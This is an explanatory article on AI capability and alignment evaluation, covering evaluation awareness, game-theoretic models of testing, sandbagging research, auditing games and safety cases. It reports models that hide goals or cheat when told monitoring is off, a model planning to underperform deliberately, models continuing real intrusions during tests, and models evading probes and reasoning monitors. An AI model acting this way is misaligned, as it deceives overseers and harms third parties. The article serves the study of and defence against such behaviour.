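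Kovařík and colleagues model testing as a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI system and, if it behaves well, releases a second copy. If the system can distinguish the test from real use, it can choose a different action in each, but otherwise it must behave the same way in both.

One of their examples shows how much this can change the meaning of a test. A company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its coding assistant has harmful aims. If it does, it writes insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks, whether or not it is in a test. The chance that such an assistant would pass 1,000 tests is:

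> 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If the odds that an assistant has harmful aims start at 50:50, 1,000 clean tests can lower them to below 1 in 20,000, provided a harmful assistant would sometimes misbehave in the tests. But if a harmful assistant would recognise every test and always behave well in them, it would pass all 1,000 too, so the odds would stay at 50:50 and further tests of the same kind wouldn't change them.

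The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's reasoning mentions being evaluated. In a 2025 training experiment by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. In a more recent test, described below, a model recognised the setting as an evaluation in every run. The figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend.

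Counts of this kind measure what a model writes, which may differ from what influences its actions. A model can write that it is probably in a test and then behave as it would have anyway, or take the test into account without mentioning it. A count may also rise partly because a model has started to put more of its reasoning into words. Evaluators can instead ask the agent outright whether it is in a test, but the question may make it suspicious.

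In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) expect these measurements to become less reliable. Some training can make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of how it reached its answer. Researchers can instead look for signs of awareness in the model's internal computation, but they usually need known examples of the behaviour they are looking for. In some experiments, models have also altered their internal activity enough to avoid detection.

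### Paired tests with different cues

Evaluators can prepare two versions of a test that differ only in cues about the setting, assign runs to them at random, and compare the results. This avoids relying on the model's own account. For example, they might give the employees on one network realistic names and call those on the other "user1" and "user2". If the agent behaves differently in the two versions, the cue is probably the cause.

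But the cue may also change how difficult the test is. Realistic employee files might contain more clues, or give the agent more irrelevant text to read. Even if the results are the same, the developer can't conclude that the agent's beliefs don't matter, because the agent may have recognised both networks as simulations.

Haroen and colleagues found a way to deal with that second problem while studying propensity, in particular models that hide their aims when they think they are being watched. None of the 13 models they first tried did this reliably, so for most of their experiments they instructed models to pursue a hidden goal only when unobserved. They compared prompts implying that monitoring was active with prompts saying it was off.

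In one test, the model Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant who could withhold unwelcome facts from a customer. When the prompt said that monitoring was off, the model withheld them in only 11 per cent of runs, and its reasoning often treated the notice as a likely trap. After the researchers trained the model on invented documents that made the notice seem credible, that rate rose to 90 per cent. The training changed the rate only slightly when the prompt said that monitoring was on. If the researchers had varied only the prompt, they would have greatly underestimated how much the model's behaviour depended on whether it believed it was being watched.

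Another experiment gave DeepSeek V3.1 programming tasks that it could not pass honestly. The training raised the model's rate of cheating from 16 to 58 per cent when a notice told it that monitoring was off. The share of responses that accepted the notice rose from 48 to 84 per cent, and the rate of cheating among them rose from 33 to 67 per cent. No response that doubted the notice involved cheating.

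If the training had only made more responses accept the notice, the overall rate would have risen to about 28 per cent (0.84 × 0.33). The rest of the increase came from more frequent cheating among the responses that accepted it. The training may have made the model more certain that nobody was watching, or more willing to cheat. The model never cheated in 100 attempts with monitoring on, which fits the first explanation better. In a similar experiment with Kimi K2.6, though, cheating under monitoring rose from 3 to 32 per cent, so the training there probably changed more than the intended belief.

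Haroen and colleagues also found that this training often damaged the models' reasoning, and they had to add another training step to limit this. The damage would be especially problematic in a capability test, because a lower score could come from either the damage or the new belief. They caution that a model may have a hidden propensity even if the training makes no difference, since it may still not have believed the notice.

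### Anthropic's tests that reached real organisations

The models in these experiments often doubted their prompts, but in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran in 2026, models trusted their prompts too much. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. In fact, the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

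All three models involved at first took the real systems for part of the exercise. They differed in what they did when they saw evidence that this was wrong:

| Model | Runs | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It recognised that the systems were real | It continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | It continued |
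| An internal research model | 1 | It concluded that the target was real | It stopped, after it had already broken in |

Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then found reasons to think it was still in a simulation. One was that the systems showed a date in 2026, which was correct, but which the model took as proof that the environment was staged. After that, it interpreted new evidence to fit its conclusion, for example by treating real automated systems as scripted parts of the exercise.

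Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic states in its analysis that when a model continued after recognising that a system was real, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But in its description of the incident, Anthropic reports this reasoning for only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model may have made the same assumption without writing it down, or it may have continued for another reason.

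The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic sees a pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it says these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of them appear in only one run each. A controlled comparison would give every model the same task several times, introduce the same evidence at the same point, and use a simulated target so that nobody could be harmed.

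The incidents also show why evaluators need to know what an agent believed when they interpret its score. The research model had broken into a company before it stopped. Scoring its run as a failure because it never found the flag would leave out the break-in, which matters more than the flag. If a model stops earlier because it thinks the target is real, its failure is weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

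What the agent should believe during a test depends on the risk being measured. A criminal can tell an agent that a real company's network is a training exercise, so a developer estimating the danger of misuse should test the agent when it believes it is in a simulation. A developer worried that the agent might attack the developer's own servers without being asked needs to know what the agent would do when it believes those servers are real.

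### One safe and three ways to report the result

Suppose a safe has 100 possible codes and allows only one attempt. Like the robber in the vault, an agent without the code can only guess. But this agent may have seen the code in its training data, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it did. She calculates its expected success as follows:

> 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

The result of 20.8 per cent combines the agent's chance of opening the safe, which is either 100 per cent or 1 per cent, with the evaluator's uncertainty about which. If she searched the training data and found the code there, her estimate would rise to 100 per cent even though the agent had not changed.

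The difference becomes visible if she repeats the test ten times with the same code, clearing the agent's memory after each run. The agent will most probably fail every time, and otherwise it will open the safe every time. The chance of exactly two successes is about 0.3 per cent, whereas it would be about 30 per cent if every run had an independent 20.8 per cent chance of success.

She can learn a lot from even one run. If the agent succeeds, the probability that it had seen the code rises from 20 to 96 per cent. If it fails despite trying to succeed, it hadn't seen the code. A hint can also help her distinguish an agent that knows the code from one that is guessing. If she tells the agent that the code is one of ten, a guesser's chance of success rises to 10 per cent, while an agent that knows the code still succeeds every time.

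Before she has run any of these tests, she could report her result in three ways:

| Report | Result | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.8% | Estimating expected losses | Describes neither possible agent |
| Worst case | 100% | Setting an upper limit | Ignores how likely the worst case is |
| Each information state | 1% without the code, 100% with it | Choosing a safeguard | Requires the evaluator to identify the states |

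An average works well when a company faces many unrelated agents, each with its own 20 per cent chance of having seen a code. With 1,000 such agents and 1,000 safes, the company should expect the agents to open about 208. But if the agents are all copies of one model and the safes all have the same code, either every agent has seen it or none has, so the company will lose all 1,000 safes or about ten. The average is still 208, but a company that prepared for 208 losses would have prepared for far too few or far too many.

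Assuming the worst case is safer for setting a limit, but the result is the same whether the chance that the agent has seen the code is 20 per cent or one in a million. If the evaluator allows every imaginable information state, she is measuring objective ability, and with perfect information any agent that can enter a code can open the safe. A worst case is useful only if it is limited to information that the agent or its user might realistically have, and the report has to state what information was excluded.

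Reporting a result for each information state helps the company decide what to do. If it changes the code, the chance of success for an agent that has seen the old one falls to about 1 per cent. Readers can also apply their own estimates of how likely the agent is to have seen the code. Someone who puts that likelihood at 50 per cent can calculate an average chance of success of 50.5 per cent. The evaluator should still publish her own estimate, since readers who see only "1 per cent or 100 per cent" can't tell how worried to be.

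### Information states on the network

The same kind of report can include what the agent believes about its setting. The next table, also invented, shows the agent's chance of reaching the restricted file on the practice network.

| What the agent knows | It takes the network for a simulation | It takes the network for real |
|---|---|---|
| Not the shared password | 30% | 10% |
| The shared password | 80% | 40% |

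Suppose the agent doesn't know the password and believes the network is simulated in 90 per cent of test runs. Its average success rate in the test will be 28 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent of real networks as real, and these are otherwise like the practice network, its average success rate on them will be 12 per cent. But a criminal who has bought the password and persuades the agent that the attack is an exercise could succeed 80 per cent of the time. A report that gave only the 28 per cent figure would overstate the risk to real networks from an agent without the password and greatly understate the risk from such a criminal.

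Reporting a separate result for each state requires more runs. If the developer divides 60 runs equally among the four states, each state gets 15. Even if all 15 runs in one state fail, the upper limit on the success rate in that state would still be about 18 per cent. The developer may therefore want to separate only the states that would lead to different decisions, such as whether to warn customers about shared passwords.

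The developer also has to decide how to assign runs to states. It can control whether the instructions contain the password, but the agent's beliefs are harder to set. If it sorts the runs afterwards by what the agent wrote, it may get the effect of belief backwards. An agent that gets further into a network sees more evidence about whether the network is real, as the research model did after breaking into the company. Agents that recognise a real network would then appear more successful, even if recognising it makes them more hesitant. Assigning the cues at random avoids this mistake, but it measures the effect of the cues, so the developer still needs evidence that they changed what the agent believed.

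## Agents that may underperform on purpose

Developers usually put tighter safeguards on a model that does well in a dangerous-capability test. An agent that recognises the test can therefore keep more freedom by deliberately failing it. Redwood Research compares this to a warden telling a prisoner to try to escape, to see how clever the prisoner is. If the prisoner rattles the door and gives up, the warden learns very little about his ability.

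A calculation shows how much weaker failure is as evidence of inability when an agent may be underperforming on purpose. Suppose the developer of the invented agent starts with the probabilities in the second column below and then watches the agent fail ten runs. Suppose also that if the agent could reach the file and tried to, it would succeed in 30 per cent of runs.

| The agent is | Probability before testing | Chance of failing all ten runs | Probability after ten failures |
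|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to reach the file | 50% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Able, and trying | 45% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Able, but failing on purpose | 5% | 100% | 8.9% |

The failures almost rule out an agent that is able and trying. They don't count against one that fails on purpose, because it would fail every run just as an unable agent would. The probability that the agent is failing on purpose rises from 5 to 8.9 per cent, and a thousand more failures would only bring it to 9.1 per cent. The developer needs a different kind of evidence to lower it.

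### The evaluation game

Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. If the assistant is initially as likely to be misaligned as not, 1,000 tests that find no insecure code almost rule out a misaligned assistant that writes such code at a fixed rate of 1 per cent. But the same results are no evidence against one that recognises every test and misbehaves only with customers.

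Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that expects to be tested and chooses how often to write insecure code to get as much of it as possible into real use. The company releases the assistant only if insecure code appears in none of the tests, and customers then use it 10,000 times.

If this assistant can't tell tests from real use, it has to use the same rate p in both. The amount of insecure code it can expect to deliver is then its chance of passing multiplied by its output after release:

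> (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × p

If an agent writes insecure code on a fraction p of its tasks, a higher p means more insecure code after release but a lower chance of release. The product of p and the chance of release is largest when p is 1/1,001, or about one task in a thousand.

| A misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Insecure code in 10,000 uses, if released |
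|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed 1% rate | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 cases |
| Chooses its rate but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 cases |
| Chooses its rate and recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 cases |

Tests that the assistant can't recognise are therefore still useful. They catch a misaligned assistant 63 per cent of the time and, when they miss it, still limit its misbehaviour to about ten of its 10,000 uses. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would hardly change the chance of catching the assistant, because it would misbehave less often to match, but it would cut the expected harm after release to about one case.

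These numbers depend heavily on the payoffs assumed for the assistant. The calculation gives it no payoff for secure code. If each piece of secure code in real use earned it even a thousandth of the payoff for a piece of insecure code, the same formula implies that its best strategy would be never to write insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading such results as facts about real systems. For example, enough tests can make the harm as small as one likes in the model, but this doesn't hold if some harmful code looks harmless to the evaluator.

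If an assistant can only sometimes tell tests from real use, whether extra tests can catch it misbehaving depends on where the clues appear. If real use often contains something that no test could contain, the assistant can behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it sees that clue, so extra tests will never catch it. If the clues appear mainly in tests, a task without clues is probably real, so the assistant may misbehave when it is unsure, and extra tests can catch it. Removing every artificial detail from a test is therefore not enough if real use has features that the test lacks.

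The game is about misbehaviour, but much of it also applies to hidden skills. An agent that wants to look harmless would give itself away by breaking into the practice network. If it can't tell that network from a real one, it has to hold back on both or risk showing its skill in the test. Holding back on both protects companies only from what the agent chooses to do, because a thief who copies the model may be able to retrain it to stop holding back. Kovařík and colleagues also note that even if an agent recognises every test, tests still set a lower bound on its capability, because it can't fake a success, but they set no upper bound.

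### Traces of holding back in the scores

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an evaluator can recognise deliberate underperformance from a series of scores alone. It uses a simulation with no language model. In each of 50 test rounds, a simulated agent chooses one of five actions and receives a random danger score between 0 and 90. The most dangerous action averages 78.4 points and the least dangerous 2.4.

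The agent's goal was to score highly, but the evaluators withdrew it if its total reached a limit. If it stayed below the limit, it could act freely for another period, so its best plan was to hold back during the test. With a limit of 1,000 points, the agent took the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten rounds, then switched to a mix of milder ones. With a limit of 200, it had to hold back sooner and more strongly.

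Dyer and colleagues then compared this agent with an incapable one that always took the least dangerous action. Their test calculates how probable a series of scores would be for each agent and takes the ratio. They tried it on 10,000 simulated series from each agent. The test separated the two almost perfectly with a limit of 500 points, however long the first agent expected to be free afterwards, but it could become almost useless with a limit of 100 points.

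A lenient limit lets the agent score points before it holds back, so its scores look different from those of an incapable agent. A strict limit nearly forces the agent to act like an incapable one. The strictest limit is also hard to defend as a safety rule, because even the incapable agent would average 120 points over 50 rounds if nobody stopped it.

Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep the agent from learning how strict the limit is or how much freedom would follow. This is difficult when developers publish their safety policies and models learn from public text. A real evaluator would also have to know how an agent behaves when it is hiding its abilities and how it behaves when it lacks them, which the simulation assumes is known. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate their test.

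### The same questions with different stakes

Evaluators can also look for underperformance by changing what the model thinks a high score will lead to. Haroen and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.6, which they had instructed to pursue a hidden goal. They gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note describing them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. According to the note, a high score would be a sign that the model could sabotage research.

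The model never underperformed on the plain questions. With the note, it underperformed on 43 per cent of them. It doubted the note in about half of its responses, and in those it nearly always answered honestly. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that made the note credible, it underperformed on 96 per cent of the questions and almost never doubted the note.

If a model scores differently on the two versions, that is good evidence that it is holding back, since the questions are identical. If the scores are the same, the model may still be hiding a skill, either because it didn't believe the note or because it had too little to gain. The comparison also needs a task that looks innocent without the note. Data analysis does, but a model told to take over a company's network could probably guess what the evaluators want to know even without the note.

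### The auditing game

To test a detection method, researchers need models they know are underperforming. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, published by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024, describes a way to make them. Researchers train a model to do badly unless its input contains a password. If the password raises the score without helping with the task, the model already had the skill. Also in 2024, Tice and colleagues found that small random changes to a model's weights could improve the scores of models told or trained to underperform.

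Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest using password-locked models. A red team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on at least one test and three were benign. The password had to raise each underperforming model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless behaviors that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

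In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal computation. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly labelling all three benign ones as underperforming. In the second phase, it had 80 hours and could also train the models on up to 16 demonstrations. It found the underperforming model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, compared with the three it would have got right by calling every model benign.

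The transcripts and prompts misled the blue team most, because the odd habits made benign models look suspicious. The probes correctly flagged one underperforming model but also gave false alarms, and the team had trouble judging when to trust their results.

Training gave the clearest result. A single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of the underperforming models. However, training sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose. This is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a model is deceptive, but a developer who wants an upper limit on danger can use the higher score in either case. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

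Taylor and colleagues made only ten such models, including five for an easier trial game, and had one blue team, so they can't estimate how often each method would fail. Their tests also used questions with clear correct answers, which are much easier to demonstrate than a 32-step attack on a network. Demonstrating the attack could also teach the model a skill it lacked.

### Built to underperform, told to, or neither

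In these experiments, researchers caused the underperformance. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and Haroen and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 a goal and told it to conceal that goal from its developers. The results show that models can underperform selectively and that evaluators can miss it, but not how often models underperform without such training or instructions.

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example in which Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers to stay below the threshold. It then suspected that it was really being tested on whether it would do this, and submitted the correct answers. The example shows that a model given a motive to underperform can come up with a plan to do so itself, but one transcript is little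 evidence of how common such plans are.

Haroen and colleagues found no reliable concealment in 13 models, all with public weights. In simple tests where the models faced threats such as decommissioning, most either refused to misbehave on grounds of honesty or misbehaved even though they knew they were being tested. This is some evidence against widespread concealment, but the tests concerned misconduct rather than deliberately low scores, and they did not include the leading closed models.

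Taylor and colleagues suggest that a developer might also cause underperformance by accident, for example by trying to erase a dangerous skill but only hiding it. Training a model not to refuse might likewise remove its open refusals but leave a less visible reluctance.

Deliberate underperformance that arises on its own may be easier or harder to find than the kind researchers train into a model. It may be easier because a model that plans to fail may write its plan down, as Claude 3.7 did, while a model trained to fail has no need to reason about failing. It may be harder because the model might resist attempts to bring out its skills, which a password-locked model has no reason to do.

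### Whether training removes underperformance

According to Redwood Research, a developer can address the risk of sandbagging by arguing either that the model is unlikely to do it or that training would have removed the behaviour.

The developer could support the first argument by showing that the model can't think of the strategy. Redwood Research thought this was plausible for models at the time, but Claude 3.7's plan makes it hard to defend now. The developer could also check whether the model's scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models normally do. A model that deliberately underperforms on a few tasks may get conspicuously low scores on them. If it underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. These checks are weaker for skills whose normal level is unknown, such as the ability to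 fool a probe.

The argument from training has three premises:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training removes underperformance that the signal penalises.

If all three hold, the model's score after training is close to what it could achieve in deployment.

The premise about the training tasks probably holds if the developer randomly divides a large collection of tasks between training and testing, but there may be few dangerous tasks to divide. Redwood Research gives an example with ten tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one of them, such as colluding with another AI system, a random division puts that task in the test set half the time. Training then leaves out that task, and the model's low score on it looks like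 inability.

Developers may choose training tasks unlike the test to avoid teaching the skill, but such training may not restore performance that a model is hiding. In the auditing game, training on the tested questions restored it, but training on tasks where the models were not holding back did not. Demonstrations can create a similar mismatch between training and test, because a model imitating someone else's text is in a different situation from one continuing its own. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model text irregularly within a demonstration, or using reinforcement learning instead.

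The premise about the training signal fails when people can't recognise or demonstrate the best behaviour available to the model. If graders give a mediocre attack on a network full marks, a model that could do much better loses nothing by stopping there. Redwood Research expects extra human effort to make up for some of this, since a person can spend a week assessing what an agent produced in five minutes. Extra effort helps less where models have a particular advantage over people, such as broad knowledge of what is on the internet.

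The best support for the third premise is that "do not hold back" is a simple rule. A few examples are enough to remove refusals, and the single demonstration in the auditing game had a similarly large effect. But if the model underperforms very rarely, training will barely penalise the behaviour, which may therefore survive. A model might also avoid its best strategies during reinforcement learning, so Redwood Research proposes that people suggest promising ones and check that the model really carries them out. Redwood also worries that training on short tasks may not bring out skills that a model picks up over weeks of work.

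Developers can use password-locked models to test whether training restores a model's full performance, but only on skills where someone has already observed that performance. These models also all underperform because someone designed them to, so Redwood Research recommends testing with several kinds of underperformance.

### Rare cues and black-box tests

A password-locked model is an extreme case of a model whose behaviour depends on a rare cue. In a black-box test, evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can find such behaviour only if an input contains the cue. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, argues that black-box tests can't reliably estimate the risk when the cue is rare in testing and common in real use. One example in the paper is a self-driving car that is tested in hardly any snow and then used where it snows on most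 days.

If a share ε of test inputs contains the cue, the chance that m random tests all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When one input in 1,000 contains the cue, evaluators need about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. This is the rule of three, applied to the cue instead of the agent's successes.

Srivastava then compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when the cue is present. Let δ be the share of real inputs that contain the cue, and L the difference that the cue makes to the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. For at least one of the two models, any method of estimating the risk has:

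> average error ≥ (δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose half of all real inputs contain the cue and the unsafe model always does harm when the cue appears. The true risk is then 50 per cent for the unsafe model and 0 for the safe one. With 100 tests and a cue in one test input per 1,000, the average error in the estimated risk is at least 11 percentage points for one of the two models. With 3,000 tests, this minimum falls to 0.6 points.

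The result is much weaker when evaluators can choose their inputs. For the same 100 tests, Srivastava's minimum error falls to about 0.02 percentage points, because the proof uses a cue that is as rare in real use as in testing. He can get a cue that is common in real use but practically impossible to find only by assuming that the deployment environment holds a cryptographic secret the evaluator lacks. Someone could build such a model, but Srivastava says his worst cases don't imply that ordinary training produces one.

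Srivastava's limits also apply only to evaluators who do nothing but query the model. Taylor and colleagues' blue team never learned the passwords, yet one demonstration brought out the password-protected skills. Srivastava recommends looking inside the model with a probe. If the probe is accurate enough and evaluators have samples of real inputs, they don't need to find the cue. He also calculates how many samples this takes, but he rejects his first figure partway through the proof and replaces it, so the exact number deserves caution. The false alarms in the auditing game suggest that an accurate probe may be hard to get.

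Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues against the wider conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. She compares the hypothesis that a model does harm at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does harm half as often. If the higher rate is 1 per cent, 138 tests in which the model does no harm halve the odds of that rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. But even 100,000 such tests can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur therefore agrees with Srivastava about very rare behaviour, but shows that ordinary tests can give good evidence about common behaviour.

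Kaur's calculation assumes that the tests are roughly independent. She acknowledges that this assumption fails if an agent recognises the evaluation and adopts one policy throughout. Further tests may then add little information.

She also shows that a good elicitation method can provide more evidence than thousands of ordinary tests. Suppose a method produces harmful behaviour from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean tests at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the method worked equally often on both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence, however high its success rate.

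The same reasoning can help the developer left with a 9.1 per cent probability that its agent could reach the file but was failing on purpose. Suppose the developer trains the agent on demonstrations, using a method that brings out a deliberately hidden skill 90 per cent of the time and doesn't teach the skill to an agent that lacks it. If the agent still fails every run, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. If the method works only half the time, the probability falls to 4.8 per cent. The developer would have to estimate the method's success rate from models that researchers built to underperform, and nobody knows how well that estimate would apply to an agent that had its own reasons to fail.

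## Whether to report strategic capacity and demonstrated ability separately

The agent reached the restricted file in three of the hypothetical developer's ten test runs. This record shows its demonstrated ability. The developer also has an opinion about the agent's strategic capacity, which is what it could do on other networks, with better tools or with a leaked password. Evaluators infer strategic capacity from the agent's options, skills and information as well as from its successes. The developer has to decide which of the two should trigger safeguards, and whether to publish one or both.

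### Three policies

A developer could act only on demonstrated ability, adding safeguards once an agent has done something dangerous in a test. None of the developers discussed here adopts this rule by name, but OpenAI came close to it in one part of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model fell short of preset levels on four tests related to designing new biological threats, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology. On one of the tests, which involved predicting how well variants of a virus's protein shell will package, Astra scored 0.528 against a level of 0.600. However, the system card also calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do.

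The opposite policy is to act on any dangerous capacity that tests can't exclude. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that Anthropic released Opus 4 with safeguards for ASL-3, one of its stricter safety levels, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with weapons to the degree that level covers. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August 2026.

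Taken literally, this policy would apply to every model. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can't set an upper limit on capabilities. If so, nobody could ever rule out a capability. Developers follow a milder version of the policy and start taking precautions once a model's results are good enough to undermine the argument that it lacks the capability. OpenAI, for example, announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities because Astra's preliminary results were strong.

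A developer could also report both claims, each with its conditions, and state which one it acts on. No organization discussed here does all of this, but several do part of it. OpenAI publishes some biology scores twice, once as measured and once with refusals counted as successes. CSIS wants evaluators to state the harmful outcome, the resources the actor already has, the obstacle the model removes, and the human and physical constraints that remain. That list covers the conditions but doesn't separate what evaluators observed from what they inferred. Anthropic describes capability tests in its system cards and assesses risk more broadly in a separate report every three to six months. This separates capability from risk, but both documents can still mix what a model did with what it could do.

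### How an inability argument works

Developers who want to show that a model is safe enough to release can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out one for cyberattacks. The case rests on inability, meaning that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. Developers could instead argue that safeguards would stop the model, or that it would reliably behave well even though it could do harm.

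The core of an inability argument has two premises:

1. If the agent could cause the harm by a certain route, it could also complete a certain proxy task.
2. The agent can't complete the proxy task, even with strong elicitation.

If causing a harm by a particular route requires a certain ability, and the agent lacks that ability, then the agent can't cause the harm by that route. Failed test runs support only the claim that the agent lacks the ability. The claim that the route requires it needs evidence about the task, for example from experts or from comparisons with people who have the relevant skill.

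Goemans and colleagues derive the proxy tasks in stages, starting from the claim that a release creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They break this claim down into "risk models", each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Capture-the-flag tasks serve as proxies for those skills, and evaluators measure the system's performance in several settings, which may include tests with human users. Each inference depends on a side-claim, such as that the list of risk models is complete or that the tasks are representative. The developer also records "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support a claim.

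Goemans and colleagues keep the list of risk models short by choosing the easiest ones. They reason that a system that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is sound when the harder attack includes the easier one as a step, but an attack that people find harder may not. For example, an agent might be bad at tricking employees over the phone and still find a software flaw that every human expert has missed.

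Goemans and colleagues don't extend the inability argument to entirely new kinds of attack, because nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't imagined. To deal with those attacks, the developer has to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when a new kind of attack appears, and respond in time.

Refusals shouldn't count as evidence that a system is unable to cause serious harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes as "intrinsic" both the argument that a system couldn't cause serious harm however anyone modified or used it and the argument that its training makes it refuse dangerous instructions. The refusal training doesn't support the inability claim, because someone with the weights could train the refusals away.

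### Objections to the argument, and replies

Barnett and Thiergart object that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have seen a model's best performance. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of a set of memory flaws. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when given several.

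A defender of inability arguments can fairly reply that the original test didn't use strong elicitation, so it never supported the second premise. But that weakness was much easier to identify after Naptime than before. A better reply is that, for misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at eliciting capabilities, which Barnett and Thiergart accept is possible in principle. But evaluators lose much of their advantage if attackers steal the weights, so the inability argument also depends on the developer's computer security.

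That reply doesn't cover harm that the agent might do unasked. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers have no examples to train on if the agent's skill is a new type of attack, and the agent may also be sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance. A claim that an agent can't do something harmful on its own initiative therefore needs more support than a claim that users can't do it with the agent's help.

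Another objection is that a model with partial skills may acquire the missing ones while it works, by reading documentation or learning from its mistakes. Evaluators can partly address this by giving the agent long runs and the manuals it would find in real use. They are less able to address the objection that some harm could occur before the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that training and internal use could already be dangerous, and that early warning signs may not appear before the dangerous capability does. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for decisions about release, so an argument built on it provides little evidence about the weeks before release.

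These objections rule out an inability argument that covers every route and every future version of the agent, but not a limited claim about a particular attacker, route, setup and period. Goemans and colleagues say that their template doesn't guarantee safety, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) doesn't claim that its sketch of an inability argument would be sound. Writing the argument down is still useful because critics can then challenge a specific premise.

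### What changed between OpenAI's two statements on Astra

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to develop, without human intervention, working exploits for previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

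In its 7 August statement, OpenAI cited expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days but published no scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still called the evidence preliminary and said Astra "may" have the capability. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

By then OpenAI could cite attacks that Astra had completed. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days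 during the test.

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts watched Astra but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI, the model could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it broke out of a browser's protected environment, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

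OpenAI doesn't say when it ran these tests, and its experts may have begun some before 7 August. But the published evidence changed from a general statement about strong results to working attacks on current software.

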